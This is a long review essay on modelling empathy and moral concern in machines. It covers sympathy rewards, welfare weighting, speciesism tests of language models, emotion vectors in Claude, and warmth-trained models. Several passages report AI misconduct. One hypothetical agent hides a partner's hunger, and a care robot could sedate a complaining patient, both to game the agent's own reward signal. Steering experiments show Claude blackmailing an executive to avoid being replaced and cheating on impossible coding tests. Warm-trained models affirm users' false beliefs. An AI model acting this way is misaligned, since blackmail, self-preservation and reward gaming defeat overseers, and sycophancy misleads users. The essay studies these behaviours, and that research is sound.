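An agent whose objective counts another's distress against it has as much reason to hide the signs of distress as to relieve it. To extend the food-sharing example, suppose the Possessor infers the Partner's energy from its expression, and could cover the Partner's face with a picture of a well-fed one while continuing to eat. Its own drive and its estimate of the Partner's drive would both be 0.05, giving a total of 0.08 at *w* = 0.5, compared with 0.37 for passing the food. The Possessor would choose the picture however large *w* was, because hiding the Partner's hunger lowers the estimate as much as ending it would, and the Possessor does not risk going hungry.

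Yoshida and Man did not encounter this problem because their agents could affect a partner's expression only by feeding it. Albarracin and colleagues told their agents the outcome of every round. Both sets of experiments therefore show what happens when information about another's welfare is reliable, but not what an agent would do if it could tamper with that information. A care robot could tamper with it in many ordinary ways, such as sedating a patient who complains or spending its time in quieter rooms.

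People face the same temptation, according to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes that people feel pleasure when a friend seems happy and displeasure when a friend seems to suffer. He calls this reward signal Sympathy Reward and traces it to a hypothetical circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The signal makes people want to relieve the friend's suffering and, less obviously, to stop noticing it. They can look away, think of the sufferer as an enemy or as less than a person, decide that he is unimportant, or find reasons to believe that he is doing fine. The simulated actor in Marsella and Gratch's EMA could do something similar by caring less about a bird she could not help.

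Byrnes thinks the human reward system partly prevents people from escaping an unpleasant signal by looking away. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, a person who knew one was nearby would learn to shut his eyes. He suggests that brains avoid this by generating the unpleasant signal from beliefs as well as sights, which is also why news of a distant friend's illness hurts. A designer could copy this by computing a robot's reward from its best estimate of the patient's condition instead of from a pain sensor. Leaving the room would then not raise the robot's reward, because its estimate would stay the same. But the robot could raise its reward by deceiving itself about the patient's condition, as people do when they rationalise someone else's misery.

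Byrnes is puzzled that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is that people enjoy imagining that others would admire their compassion, a signal he calls Approval Reward. Anxiety can also hold their attention on a problem against their will, and love gives them further reasons to stay. If he is right, sympathy alone is a poor specification of compassion, and an agent needs a separate reason to keep paying attention, which could be a reward for finding out how someone is. The learning agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma already have a term that values information about how much their partner cares about them, but not about how the partner is faring. Albarracin and colleagues have not yet measured the term's separate effect.

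In the comments, one reader pointed out that people can feel real compassion for a wounded enemy, whereas Byrnes's model makes an enemy's suffering pleasant. Byrnes replied that a person can switch between seeing someone as an enemy and as a friend within a second or two, depending on what he attends to. The reader worried that Byrnes was adding parts to his model as he went along and suggested ways to test it, such as recording people's facial muscle activity while prompting them to admire someone and then condemn the same person. Byrnes doubted that such experiments would settle much, because he could easily explain either result.

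That answer is candid, but it is a serious weakness in a theory of the brain. If the switch between friend and enemy can happen at any moment and nobody can observe it directly, it can explain almost any reaction after the fact. The warning for designers still holds without a circuit in the hypothalamus, because it applies to any agent that learns from a signal and has some influence over it.

### Agents that others can exploit

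The Prisoner's Dilemma also shows that a selfish partner can exploit an agent whose concern for others is fixed. When Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent with λ = 0.6 with a purely selfish one, the selfish agent earned about 5 points more in every round. In another test, an agent with the same weight played 100 rounds against a partner that always defected. It predicted each defection almost perfectly but kept cooperating, so it earned nothing while its partner earned the maximum.

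The agent's objective is a weighted sum of the two payoffs, so at λ = 0.6 being exploited by its partner is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3. Mutual cooperation is also worth 3, and mutual defection is worth only 1. The agent is therefore indifferent between being exploited and mutual cooperation, and at any higher weight it would prefer to be exploited. Better forecasts cannot protect it, because its objective gives it no reason to avoid exploitation. Anyone who thinks it ought to resist must want something from it besides concern for welfare, such as fairness, self-respect, or enough resources left over to help somebody else.

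Albarracin and colleagues propose that future agents should adjust λ, the weight they give a partner's welfare, to their estimate of how much the partner cares in return. This would stop the losses from exploitation, but it would also make concern conditional on reciprocity. A care robot might then give less attention to a patient who is rude or too ill to show it any consideration. A designer could avoid this by keeping λ constant and separately limiting what others may take. The robot would still count an exploiter's welfare but refuse to hand over all the medicine.

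Groups can protect themselves by punishing those who take advantage. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since guilt produced cooperation only when every agent in the group had it. One envious agent in five was enough to police the Harvest orchard, but this required many fines. Their results suggest that guilt works well among agents who share it, but that envy is more robust.

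An exploiter may also lie about how it feels. Byrnes notes that if one person cares about another's feelings, the other can manipulate him by having the right feelings or acting them well. Agents in the food-sharing task could not fake their faces, because a fixed network computed them from the agents' energy. Human patients can exaggerate pain to get opioids, and a robot that took every grimace as real would supply them. Letting the robot doubt what it sees could prevent this, but it would reopen the earlier loophole if the robot gains by concluding that a patient is fine. Such a robot should not be the only judge of whether the patient is pretending.

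### Whose idea of welfare

Even an honest agent with good information needs a model of the other's welfare, and the easiest model to use is itself. In the food-sharing task, the Possessor interprets the Partner's expression by the rules that govern its own, and judges the Partner's needs against its own ideal energy level. This works because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same body. If the Partner were healthiest at a lower energy level, the Possessor would overfeed it and record a success. Byrnes describes a human version, in which a person who assumes that others resemble him tries to put them in situations he would enjoy. Training a network to represent self and other in similar ways could strengthen this tendency, because it rewards ignoring the differences between them.

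The problem would remain even if an agent knew someone's feelings exactly, because people care about more than how they feel. Byrnes points out that sympathy gives us some motive to intervene in ways that those affected would refuse, such as slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink or stopping someone's struggle when he finds meaning in it. He includes lobotomies among the historical examples. He thinks people hold back mostly because they want approval. An agent with a sympathy term but no wish for approval would have nothing to restrain it, since the drive equation includes the Partner's hunger but has no term for consent.

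Moral concern would cover the refusal as well as the unhappiness. It would also cover a search of the injured man's wallet, even if he never found out and so felt no different. A designer could add terms for consent and property, but that would mean listing what matters, and any such list risks leaving something out.

Franzmeyer's method is attractive here because it leaves the choice to the person concerned. An agent that preserves a patient's options has a reason not to sedate him secretly, since sedation would limit what he can do. But if the agent looked only a few minutes ahead, it would also have a reason to unlock the medicine cupboard for a patient who wants to take an overdose. If it looked further, it would count all the states that death rules out and keep the cupboard locked, against his wishes. The designer sets how far ahead the agent looks, and so decides when it may overrule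 the patient.

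## Whose interests count, and how much

The simulated helpers each had one partner or a small group of players like themselves. A care robot on a hospital ward might have twenty patients, several anxious visitors and a guide dog. Even if it read every feeling correctly and had the goal of relieving all their distress, it couldn't help everyone at once. Moral concern therefore has to include a way of choosing whom to help, and empathy is poorly suited to making that choice.

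### The girl on the waiting list

Batson and colleagues (1995), in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, played people an interview with Sheri Summers, a seriously ill ten-year-old waiting for a charity's help. Listeners could move her into a group that would get help at once, ahead of children who needed it more. About a third of those asked to listen objectively did so, compared with nearly three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt. In another experiment, people assigned tasks to workers, and those who empathised with one worker tended to favour that worker, even though they agreed with the other participants that this was less fair and less moral.

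Empathy looks better when the helper gives something up than when, as on Sheri's waiting list, helping one child disadvantages other sick children. *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* describes a game in which people divided money between themselves and someone else. They normally split it fairly evenly, but gave away over 70% once the researchers had led them to empathise with a suffering recipient.

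People usually empathise most with those who are near, visible and like themselves, but likeness may matter less than it seems. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, describes an experiment in which female students read about Kayla, who was recovering from a broken leg and was presented as a fellow student, a three-year-old child, a dog or a puppy. On a scale from 1 to 7, the readers' concern averaged 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy, although they rated the student as most like themselves. Batson thinks that concern for strangers grew out of parental care. The primatologist Frans de Waal replied that closeness still matters, since mice become more sensitive to pain after seeing another mouse in pain, but only if they know that mouse. On both views, how much concern people feel depends on something other than how much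 help is needed.

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy distributes concern unevenly. He compares it to a spotlight because it focuses on one person and leaves out everyone else. It also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people harmed, since nobody feels a thousand times worse about a thousand deaths than about one. Public generosity can be just as uneven. A large fund compensated the families of people killed on 11 September 2001, while families bereaved by the Oklahoma City bombing had nothing comparable. Bloom would prefer people to care about others without sharing their pain, and then reason about how to do the most good.

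Camassa (2019), in *I Don't Want Your Compassion!*, agrees with the philosopher Jesse Prinz that people can judge an act wrong without empathy, as they do with tax evasion, which has no obvious victim to feel for. But he thinks children need empathy to learn why harming others is wrong. A parent who asks "How would you feel if she did the same to you?" leads a child to connect the harm with a bad feeling, and eventually the child feels guilty before doing any harm. Camassa suspects that without this, "don't be greedy" would remain a rule that somebody else imposed. Prinz replies that punishment, praise and good role models may be enough, and Camassa admits that the evidence does not settle the question.

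This is a good defence of empathy in bringing up children, but it doesn't show that a designer has to build empathy into a machine. The designer can make the machine give weight to others' welfare directly, without its having to learn to do so from guilt.

### Training people to feel with and to feel for

Experiments that train empathy and compassion separately offer some guidance on which a computational model should copy. In *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014), Klimecki and colleagues taught one group of women to share other people's feelings and then taught the same women compassion. A control group practised memory skills. After the empathy course, videos of people suffering made the first group feel worse and produced more activity in brain regions associated with empathy for pain. The compassion course reversed the rise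 in distress, increased positive feelings and activated a separate network of brain regions.

The study was small, with 25 women in the first group and 28 in the second. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* lists one six-hour day for each course, plus some practice at home. The researchers did not assign the women to groups at random. The amount of practice did not predict the results. Because the compassion course always came second, its effect may also depend on the empathy course before it.

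Later work supports the broad distinction. *Differential benefits of mental training types* found that emotional training raised people's ratings of their own compassion more than training in attention or perspective-taking, though the effect depended on the order of the courses. In *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, app-based training changed empathy and compassion but not the ability to work out what others think. *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game* reports more helping after a short course.

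A designer choosing between the two should therefore model compassion. The robot needs a state that makes it help, and shared distress can just as easily make an agent want to get away. The usual argument for compassion, that it protects carers from burnout, matters less for a robot because it can't burn out.

Compassion doesn't remove favouritism, however. The people who moved Sheri up the list felt what Batson calls "empathic concern", which is closer to compassion than to shared pain. Compassion training is meant to widen people's concern. Klimecki (2015) describes an exercise in which people take the friendliness they feel towards someone they love and extend it to other beings. This may lead them to consider more beings, but it doesn't settle how to choose when helping one means neglecting another.

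### Concern as a weighted sum

The simplest way to make such choices explicit is to add up everyone's welfare, with a weight for each being:

value of an action = Σ *w*ᵢ · *u*ᵢ(action)

Here *u*ᵢ is how well the action turns out for being *i*, and *w*ᵢ is how much that being's welfare counts. The weight an agent gave its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example of *w*ᵢ with only two beings. With more beings, the designer must make several decisions.

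Anyone missing from the list has a weight of zero. A designer who includes only "patients" has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the visitors and the guide dog don't count. Equal weights seem right for twenty patients on a ward. But most people think a parent should put her own child ahead of a stranger's, and a robot assigned to look after one man should perhaps give his interests extra weight. Designers could take the weights from a public survey, as researchers have done for driverless cars, but the weights most people choose may not be fair.

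Comparing one being's welfare with another's is also a problem. If one patient rates his pain an 8 and another rates hers a 4, she may just be less inclined to complain. Doubling the scale for someone's welfare has the same effect as doubling that person's weight, so equal weights mean little without a common scale. A designer could score each being's worst possible state as 0 and its best as 1, but this assumes that a mouse has as much to gain or lose as a person.

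Suppose a program manages a farm's budget, which covers only one of two improvements. Physiotherapy would spare a worker 100 hours of back pain. Softer flooring would spare each of 500 hens 10 hours of foot pain, a total of 5,000 hours. One designer believes that a hen's smaller brain makes its pain much fainter, and counts an hour of it as 0.01 of an hour of human pain. Another thinks that if hens feel pain at all, they suffer as much as people do, but is only 10% sure that hens feel pain, and so uses 0.1. These numbers are invented, but both designers' reasoning is defensible.

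| Weight on a hen's pain | Benefit to worker | Benefit to hens | Program pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | Physiotherapy |
| 0.1 | 100 | 500 | Flooring |

The decision changes at a weight of 0.02, and nobody can measure a hen's experience precisely enough to tell whether the correct weight is above or below that.

A designer might also reject the sum because it allows many small benefits to outweigh one large one, so that preventing enough mild headaches could count for more than preventing a death. If the program instead helped whichever individual stood to gain most, it would choose the worker whichever weight it used, because no single hen is spared more than 10 hours. Other rules keep the sum but give extra weight to the worst off.

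In the trolley cases, no fixed weight for the one man's interests gives both of the usual verdicts, which are to divert the trolley in the switch case and not to push the man off the footbridge. If each of the five people has a weight of 1 and death is equally bad for everyone, diverting is better only if the one man's weight is below 5, while not pushing is better only if his weight is above 5. To reproduce both verdicts, a model also needs a rule about how the harm comes about, such as a right not to be pushed.

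### The weights in language models

Developers of language models rarely write down how much weight a hen's interests should get. The models learn attitudes to animals largely from human writing, and *Speciesist bias in AI (2022)* warned that they would repeat the speciesism in that writing, meaning discrimination against beings because of their species.

Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) tested language models for harm to animals by asking them questions, some from Reddit and some synthetic, and having another model judge the answers. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested attitudes more directly. They wrote 1,003 speciesist statements with a model's help, such as a remark in praise of a pigskin jacket, and asked 17 models whether each was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but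 only 34% as wrong. Because every statement was speciesist by design, a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% on the first question. Scoring "wrong" as the right answer to the second question also assumes a contested view, since many people see nothing wrong with leather.

The same researchers gave seven models dilemmas that psychologists had used with people. When asked which of two sinking boats to save, the models nearly always chose the one carrying a single human over one carrying 100 dogs or pigs, and they favoured humans more strongly than adults or children did. But when the choice was whether to give a life-saving medicine to a human or a chimpanzee with equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference, while people chose the human. Five of the seven models favoured a more capable chimpanzee over a less capable human.

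These answers might come from weighting beings by mental capacity, which would be less speciesist but not obviously kinder. Nearly all the models also strongly favoured a more capable human over a less capable one, while people showed only a weak preference. A care robot with those weights would give patients with dementia the lowest priority. Jotautaitė and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation because the questions drew attention to capacity, and the models' answers might have reflected whatever the questions emphasised.

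Capacity does not explain everything, either. When four models were asked to continue sentences about killing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, they did so in a neutral or approving way 59% of the time. When the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins, they refused 95% of the time. Pigs are hardly less capable than cats, so these answers look more like Western custom than a consistent weighting of the animals' interests.

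All of these tests use written answers. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) instead tested actions, by giving ten models tools for booking trips. A customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville without mentioning animals, and the model could book a bullfight or a flamenco show. Across 13 such scenarios, an agent choosing at random would have avoided harmful attractions 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 each did so 19% of the time.

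Chance is a misleading comparison here, because the researchers made the harmful option the closest match to each request. Human travel agents might well book the bullfight too, but the researchers have not yet tested any. Comparing different instructions is more informative. When the instructions described a travel company that cared about "the people, animals, and places" its trips affected, the models avoided harm 17 to 77 percentage points more often. They could take animals into account, but mostly didn't unless the instructions prompted them to.

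The models' choices also varied by activity. On average they avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to avoid an activity more often when animal welfare made up a larger share of public discussion about it. Thirteen scenarios are too few to establish the cause, but the pattern resembles Bloom's description of empathy as a spotlight, here directed by publicity.

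### Training compassion into a model

Developers could try to change these attitudes by changing a model's training data. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 2,500 synthetic documents that linked being a helpful AI assistant with compassion for animals. Most were written as reports from respected institutions, with invented findings, and none stated that the model ought to care. For comparison, they trained another copy on questions about animals paired with compassionate answers.

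The researchers then asked both copies 26 new questions, and another model marked the answers on points such as whether they considered animals' interests and offered less harmful alternatives. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. The format may not explain the difference, because the documents contained about 5.1 million relevant tokens (fragments of words) and the questions and answers only 0.2 million. In a separate comparison, a model trained on documents about animals gave answers that were more compassionate towards humans than those of a model trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned humans.

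The advantage did not last. The scores were 47.9% and 41.7% after 2,500 examples of ordinary training unrelated to animals, and practically equal after 5,000. *Helpfulness Hurts (2026)*, which also used a single model of this size, found that later training in helpfulness eroded compassion for animals more than training in coding did. This may be because helpfulness training rewards a model for satisfying the person asking, and the animals affected by the answer are never the ones asking. If so, developers who want a model to keep its concern for animals may need to include animals in the helpfulness training itself. *Helpfulness Hurts* suggests this but did not test it.

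## Emotion and empathy in language models

The emotions in EMA and in programs based on the OCC scheme come from rules that people wrote. Nobody writes such rules for a language model, but it has to learn something about emotion to predict human text. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a novel makes different choices from a calm one. Developers later train the model to write the replies of one character, a helpful AI assistant. They can't specify how this assistant should behave in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people.

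In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this learning inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

### Finding a direction for each emotion

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every fragment of a word. The researchers wanted to find the pattern of activations that goes with each emotion. They had Claude write short stories for 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", with 12 stories per word on each of 100 topics, such as a student who doesn't get a scholarship. Claude had to convey the emotion through behaviour, speech and circumstances, without using the word or a direct synonym. The researchers then recorded the model's activations on these stories, leaving out the opening of each, and averaged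 them for each emotion.

An average of this kind also reflects everything else the stories have in common, including the fact that they are stories. The researchers therefore subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions in which its activations varied most, and removed those directions from the result:

emotion vector = (average for this emotion − average for all emotions) − the part that lies along the neutral directions

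In an invented example where activations have only three numbers, they average (6, 1, 7) for stories about sadness and (5, 3, 3) for stories about all emotions. The difference is (1, −2, 4). If neutral dialogues vary mainly in the first number, which might track how formal the text is, that number is set to 0 and the vector for sadness is (0, −2, 4). A new text activates the vector to the extent that its activations point in the same direction.

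The vectors differ mainly along a line from unpleasant to pleasant, and their positions on it correlate well with people's ratings of the same words (0.81). Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, because much simpler models of word meaning would probably show something similar.

The researchers also ran a more demanding test of whether the vectors respond to what a message means. In one message, a user says he feels great because Tylenol has taken away all his pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, the "terrified" vector became more active, especially just before the reply. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the vector must be responding to the danger he is in rather than his mood.

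### Whose emotion the vectors represent

The model's reaction is rather unlike affective empathy. The researchers tested eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotional tone from the user's. One user planned to drive through the night without having slept, and another complained that the last answer was useless. In every case the "loving" vector became much more active just before the reply, whatever the user had expressed. The vectors' activity at that point had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotional tone of the reply, compared with 0.59 for their activity at the end of the user's message.

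The model also reacts to the interests of people outside the conversation. When a user asked for ways to keep young, poorer players spending on a game with elements of chance, the "angry" vector was active while the model listed the harms and less active once the model had refused.

In dialogues, the researchers found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost unrelated set for the other party's. The model can therefore keep track of whose emotion is whose, which is one of de Vignemont and Singer's conditions for empathy. Neither set is specific to the assistant. The same directions worked when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", and the vectors also track the feelings of characters in stories. They seem to be general representations of people's emotions that the model also uses when it writes as the assistant.

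The researchers also did not find an emotion that lasts. The vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers trained a separate detector to pick up a speaker's lasting emotion, even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. On dialogues like those in its training data, it chose the right one of 15 emotions 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. On ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

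A lasting state could still exist in a form that these methods miss. But the model can also work out the relevant emotion again from earlier text when needed, so a chatbot that seems steadily concerned about a widow over a long conversation may be producing that concern afresh at each step. Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and that depend on the model's internal representation of it. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

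### What steering changes

A vector might be active during some behaviour without causing it. To test whether it does cause it, the researchers steer the model by adding the vector to its activations, or subtracting it, and see whether the behaviour changes. They express the strength of steering as a fraction of the activations' usual size.

The researchers first tested preferences. They asked Claude to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. From these they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

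The researchers then steered the model at strength 0.5 while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over another half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after the first change and 15% after the second. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that had best predicted the model's preferences also changed them most.

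A strength of 0.5 is a large disturbance, and the model only had to pick the letter A or B. Much weaker steering also changed what it did in more realistic tasks. In one, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. In another, it has to write code that adds up a list of numbers faster than is possible without cheating. It can cheat because the numbers in the test lists happen to be evenly spaced, so a formula passes the tests but gives wrong answers for other lists. The table shows how often it blackmailed the executive and how often it cheated.

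| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. The same change in steering for "calm" lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

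The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version detected that the scenario was a test so often that it blackmailed no one. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the released model rarely behaves this way. The figures are therefore evidence of what the vectors do, but a poor guide to how often Claude would blackmail someone.

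Other emotions had less predictable effects. A little "angry" steering increased blackmail, but a lot led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model expressed few of the moral reservations it normally voiced even when it chose blackmail, so something like unease may help to restrain it.

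These experiments are strong evidence of functional states, since situations activate the vectors and the vectors change behaviour. They provide less evidence of compassion, even if a functional state could be enough for it. "Compassionate" is one of the 171 words, but the blackmail and cheating tests measure misconduct, not whether a vector makes the model do more for someone who is suffering.

The coding tasks also showed that the model's tone can be misleading. Steering it away from "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters, but steering it towards "desperate" could make it cheat while its written reasoning stayed composed, with no sign in the transcript of the state driving the behaviour.

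### A partial replication in small models

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, tried similar methods on models that anyone can download. Jeong used 20 of the emotions to steer nine models, the smallest of which was GPT-2, and all nine responded in the expected direction. A separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 comparisons. When Jeong steered GPT-2 towards "calm" after an aggressive prompt, doubling the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the classifier's estimated probability that the text was angry from 94.5% to 4.1%. Stronger steering often made the text incoherent or reduced it to a single repeated word.

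The small models seemed to differ in one respect from Claude, whose vectors for joy and sadness point in broadly opposite directions. Jeong found no pair of opposite emotions in the small models for which this was true. Jeong suggests that small models may lack the capacity to organise emotions into pleasant and unpleasant ones, though the tendency of all their activations to point in similar directions may also contribute.

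The choice of baseline could also explain it. Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average for all emotions. Suppose that happy stories average (3, 1), sad stories (3, −1) and neutral text (0, 0). Subtracting the neutral average leaves two vectors that point in similar directions, because both kinds of story are emotional. Subtracting the average of the two emotions, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposites. Some vectors must point away from each other when they are measured from their own average, so the two studies are not comparable on this point.

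Jeong's work supports the claim that steering can change the emotional tone of a model's writing, even when the model is very small. It did not test preferences, blackmail or cheating. The evidence that emotion vectors affect those still comes from a single model, studied by the company that made it.

### How people rate machine empathy

People who use chatbots see only the words, and from these they often rate machines as more empathetic than humans. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people in total. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. They rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5, then chose the better one.

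In the third experiment, the human replies came from five trained volunteers on crisis lines in Toronto. GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 for compassion, compared with 3.47 for the volunteers' replies. The researchers told roughly half of the participants which replies came from AI.

| | Source hidden | Source labelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's lead in compassion (points) | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| How often participants preferred GPT-4's reply | 74% | 62% |

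The label cut GPT-4's lead by more than half. In the fourth experiment, where every reply had a label, GPT-4 still scored 3.91 against 3.41. Its lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds. The volunteers normally help people by telephone, but here they had to write. Members of the public picked for their empathetic replies did about as well. The raters were also onlookers who did not need comfort themselves.

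People who receive a reply may care more about who wrote it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which AI replies generally made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard if they believed a reply came from AI. When all the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by AI and humans. People may react this way to replies they think are from AI partly out of prejudice against machines. The reaction may also be reasonable, because a kind message from a person is evidence that somebody cares and has taken some trouble, while the same words from a chatbot are much weaker evidence of that.

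Studies in medicine have produced similar ratings. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reviews eight studies that measured empathy. Most rated language models at least as highly as doctors. In one, by Ayers and colleagues (2023), clinicians judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions empathetic, compared with 4.6% of doctors' answers. However, ChatGPT's answers were longer, and busy doctors answering strangers online may not have been trying to comfort them.

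### Warmth at the expense of truth

A high rating for compassion means that a reply sounds caring, but not that it is true or helpful. Experiments that make models warmer suggest that a reply can sound caring and still be false or unhelpful.

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude in conversations that invited sycophancy, or pleasing the user at the expense of the truth. Steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher than necessary. One user was afraid to paint disasters because he believed his paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude politely explained how coincidences can mislead people and suggested a way to test the belief. With "loving" at strength 0.1, it told him he had a gift and encouraged him to paint scenes of hope. At −0.1, it rejected the belief more bluntly and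 did not acknowledge his fear.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found a similar trade-off when they trained models to be warmer. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them with more empathy and validation but the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

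The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made more errors on all four kinds of question, and the increase was largest in medicine, at 8.6 percentage points. The size of the increase also depended on what else the user said.

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
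| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, higher than most of these averages. It also reports that warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. For example, if a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat, the original model might correct him, while the warm one might sympathise and agree.

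Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold versions were about as accurate as the originals, sometimes more so. The warm versions mostly kept their general knowledge and mathematical ability, and refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were somewhat shorter, but this explained little of the difference in accuracy. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

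This is good evidence that something about the warm training caused the errors, but warmth might not be the only cause. GPT-4o may have softened corrections as it rewrote the replies, in which case the models learned from examples that were already less frank. The researchers checked for changes in content, but only in a random sample of 50 replies. All five models also date from 2024, and companies may now train warmth more carefully.

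Even so, the result shows how a developer can improve the expression of empathy without serving its recipient. The training examples rewarded sympathetic and validating language, whether or not it left the user better informed or safer. In human writing, such language often accompanies white lies and softened truths, so a model that learns the language may well learn those too. The warm models did worst with sad users, the people a designer of empathetic machines would most want to help. A care robot that discourages patients from reporting pain likewise fails the people it is meant to help.

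Warmth and honesty can also go together. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Both versions received a message from a user who said she had stopped talking to most people because only the AI understood her, and who asked it not to tell her to cut back on their conversations. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both versions. The earlier version replied that it was honoured by her trust before expressing concern, and offered to help her maintain their "special connection". The later version told her directly that it was worried about her isolation, and that understanding her meant being honest with her.

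That is only one conversation, and the model's developer chose it, but it suggests that training can separate affection from flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding models for warmth and accuracy together, or training them on replies from skilled therapists, who have to disagree with people kindly. They have not yet tested either method.

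## Models of how people judge trolley cases

Most people accept diverting the trolley in the switch case but reject pushing the man in the footbridge case. A designer who wants a machine to judge as people do needs to know why, because two machines could give these answers for different reasons and then judge a new case differently. The loop case helps separate the reasons because the bystander only throws a switch, as in the switch case, but needs the trolley to hit a man, as in the footbridge case.

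Hauser and colleagues asked a large number of people about all three cases in an online survey published in 2007. In the switch case, 85% of people thought it was permissible to divert the trolley, compared with 56% in the loop case. Only 12% thought it was permissible to push the man off the footbridge.

### Emotion and calculation

In *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment*, Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) scanned the brains of people considering moral dilemmas. They separated "personal" dilemmas, where someone does harm at close quarters, as in the footbridge case, from "impersonal" ones such as the switch case. Brain regions linked with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas, and the researchers argued that this emotional response influences people's verdicts.

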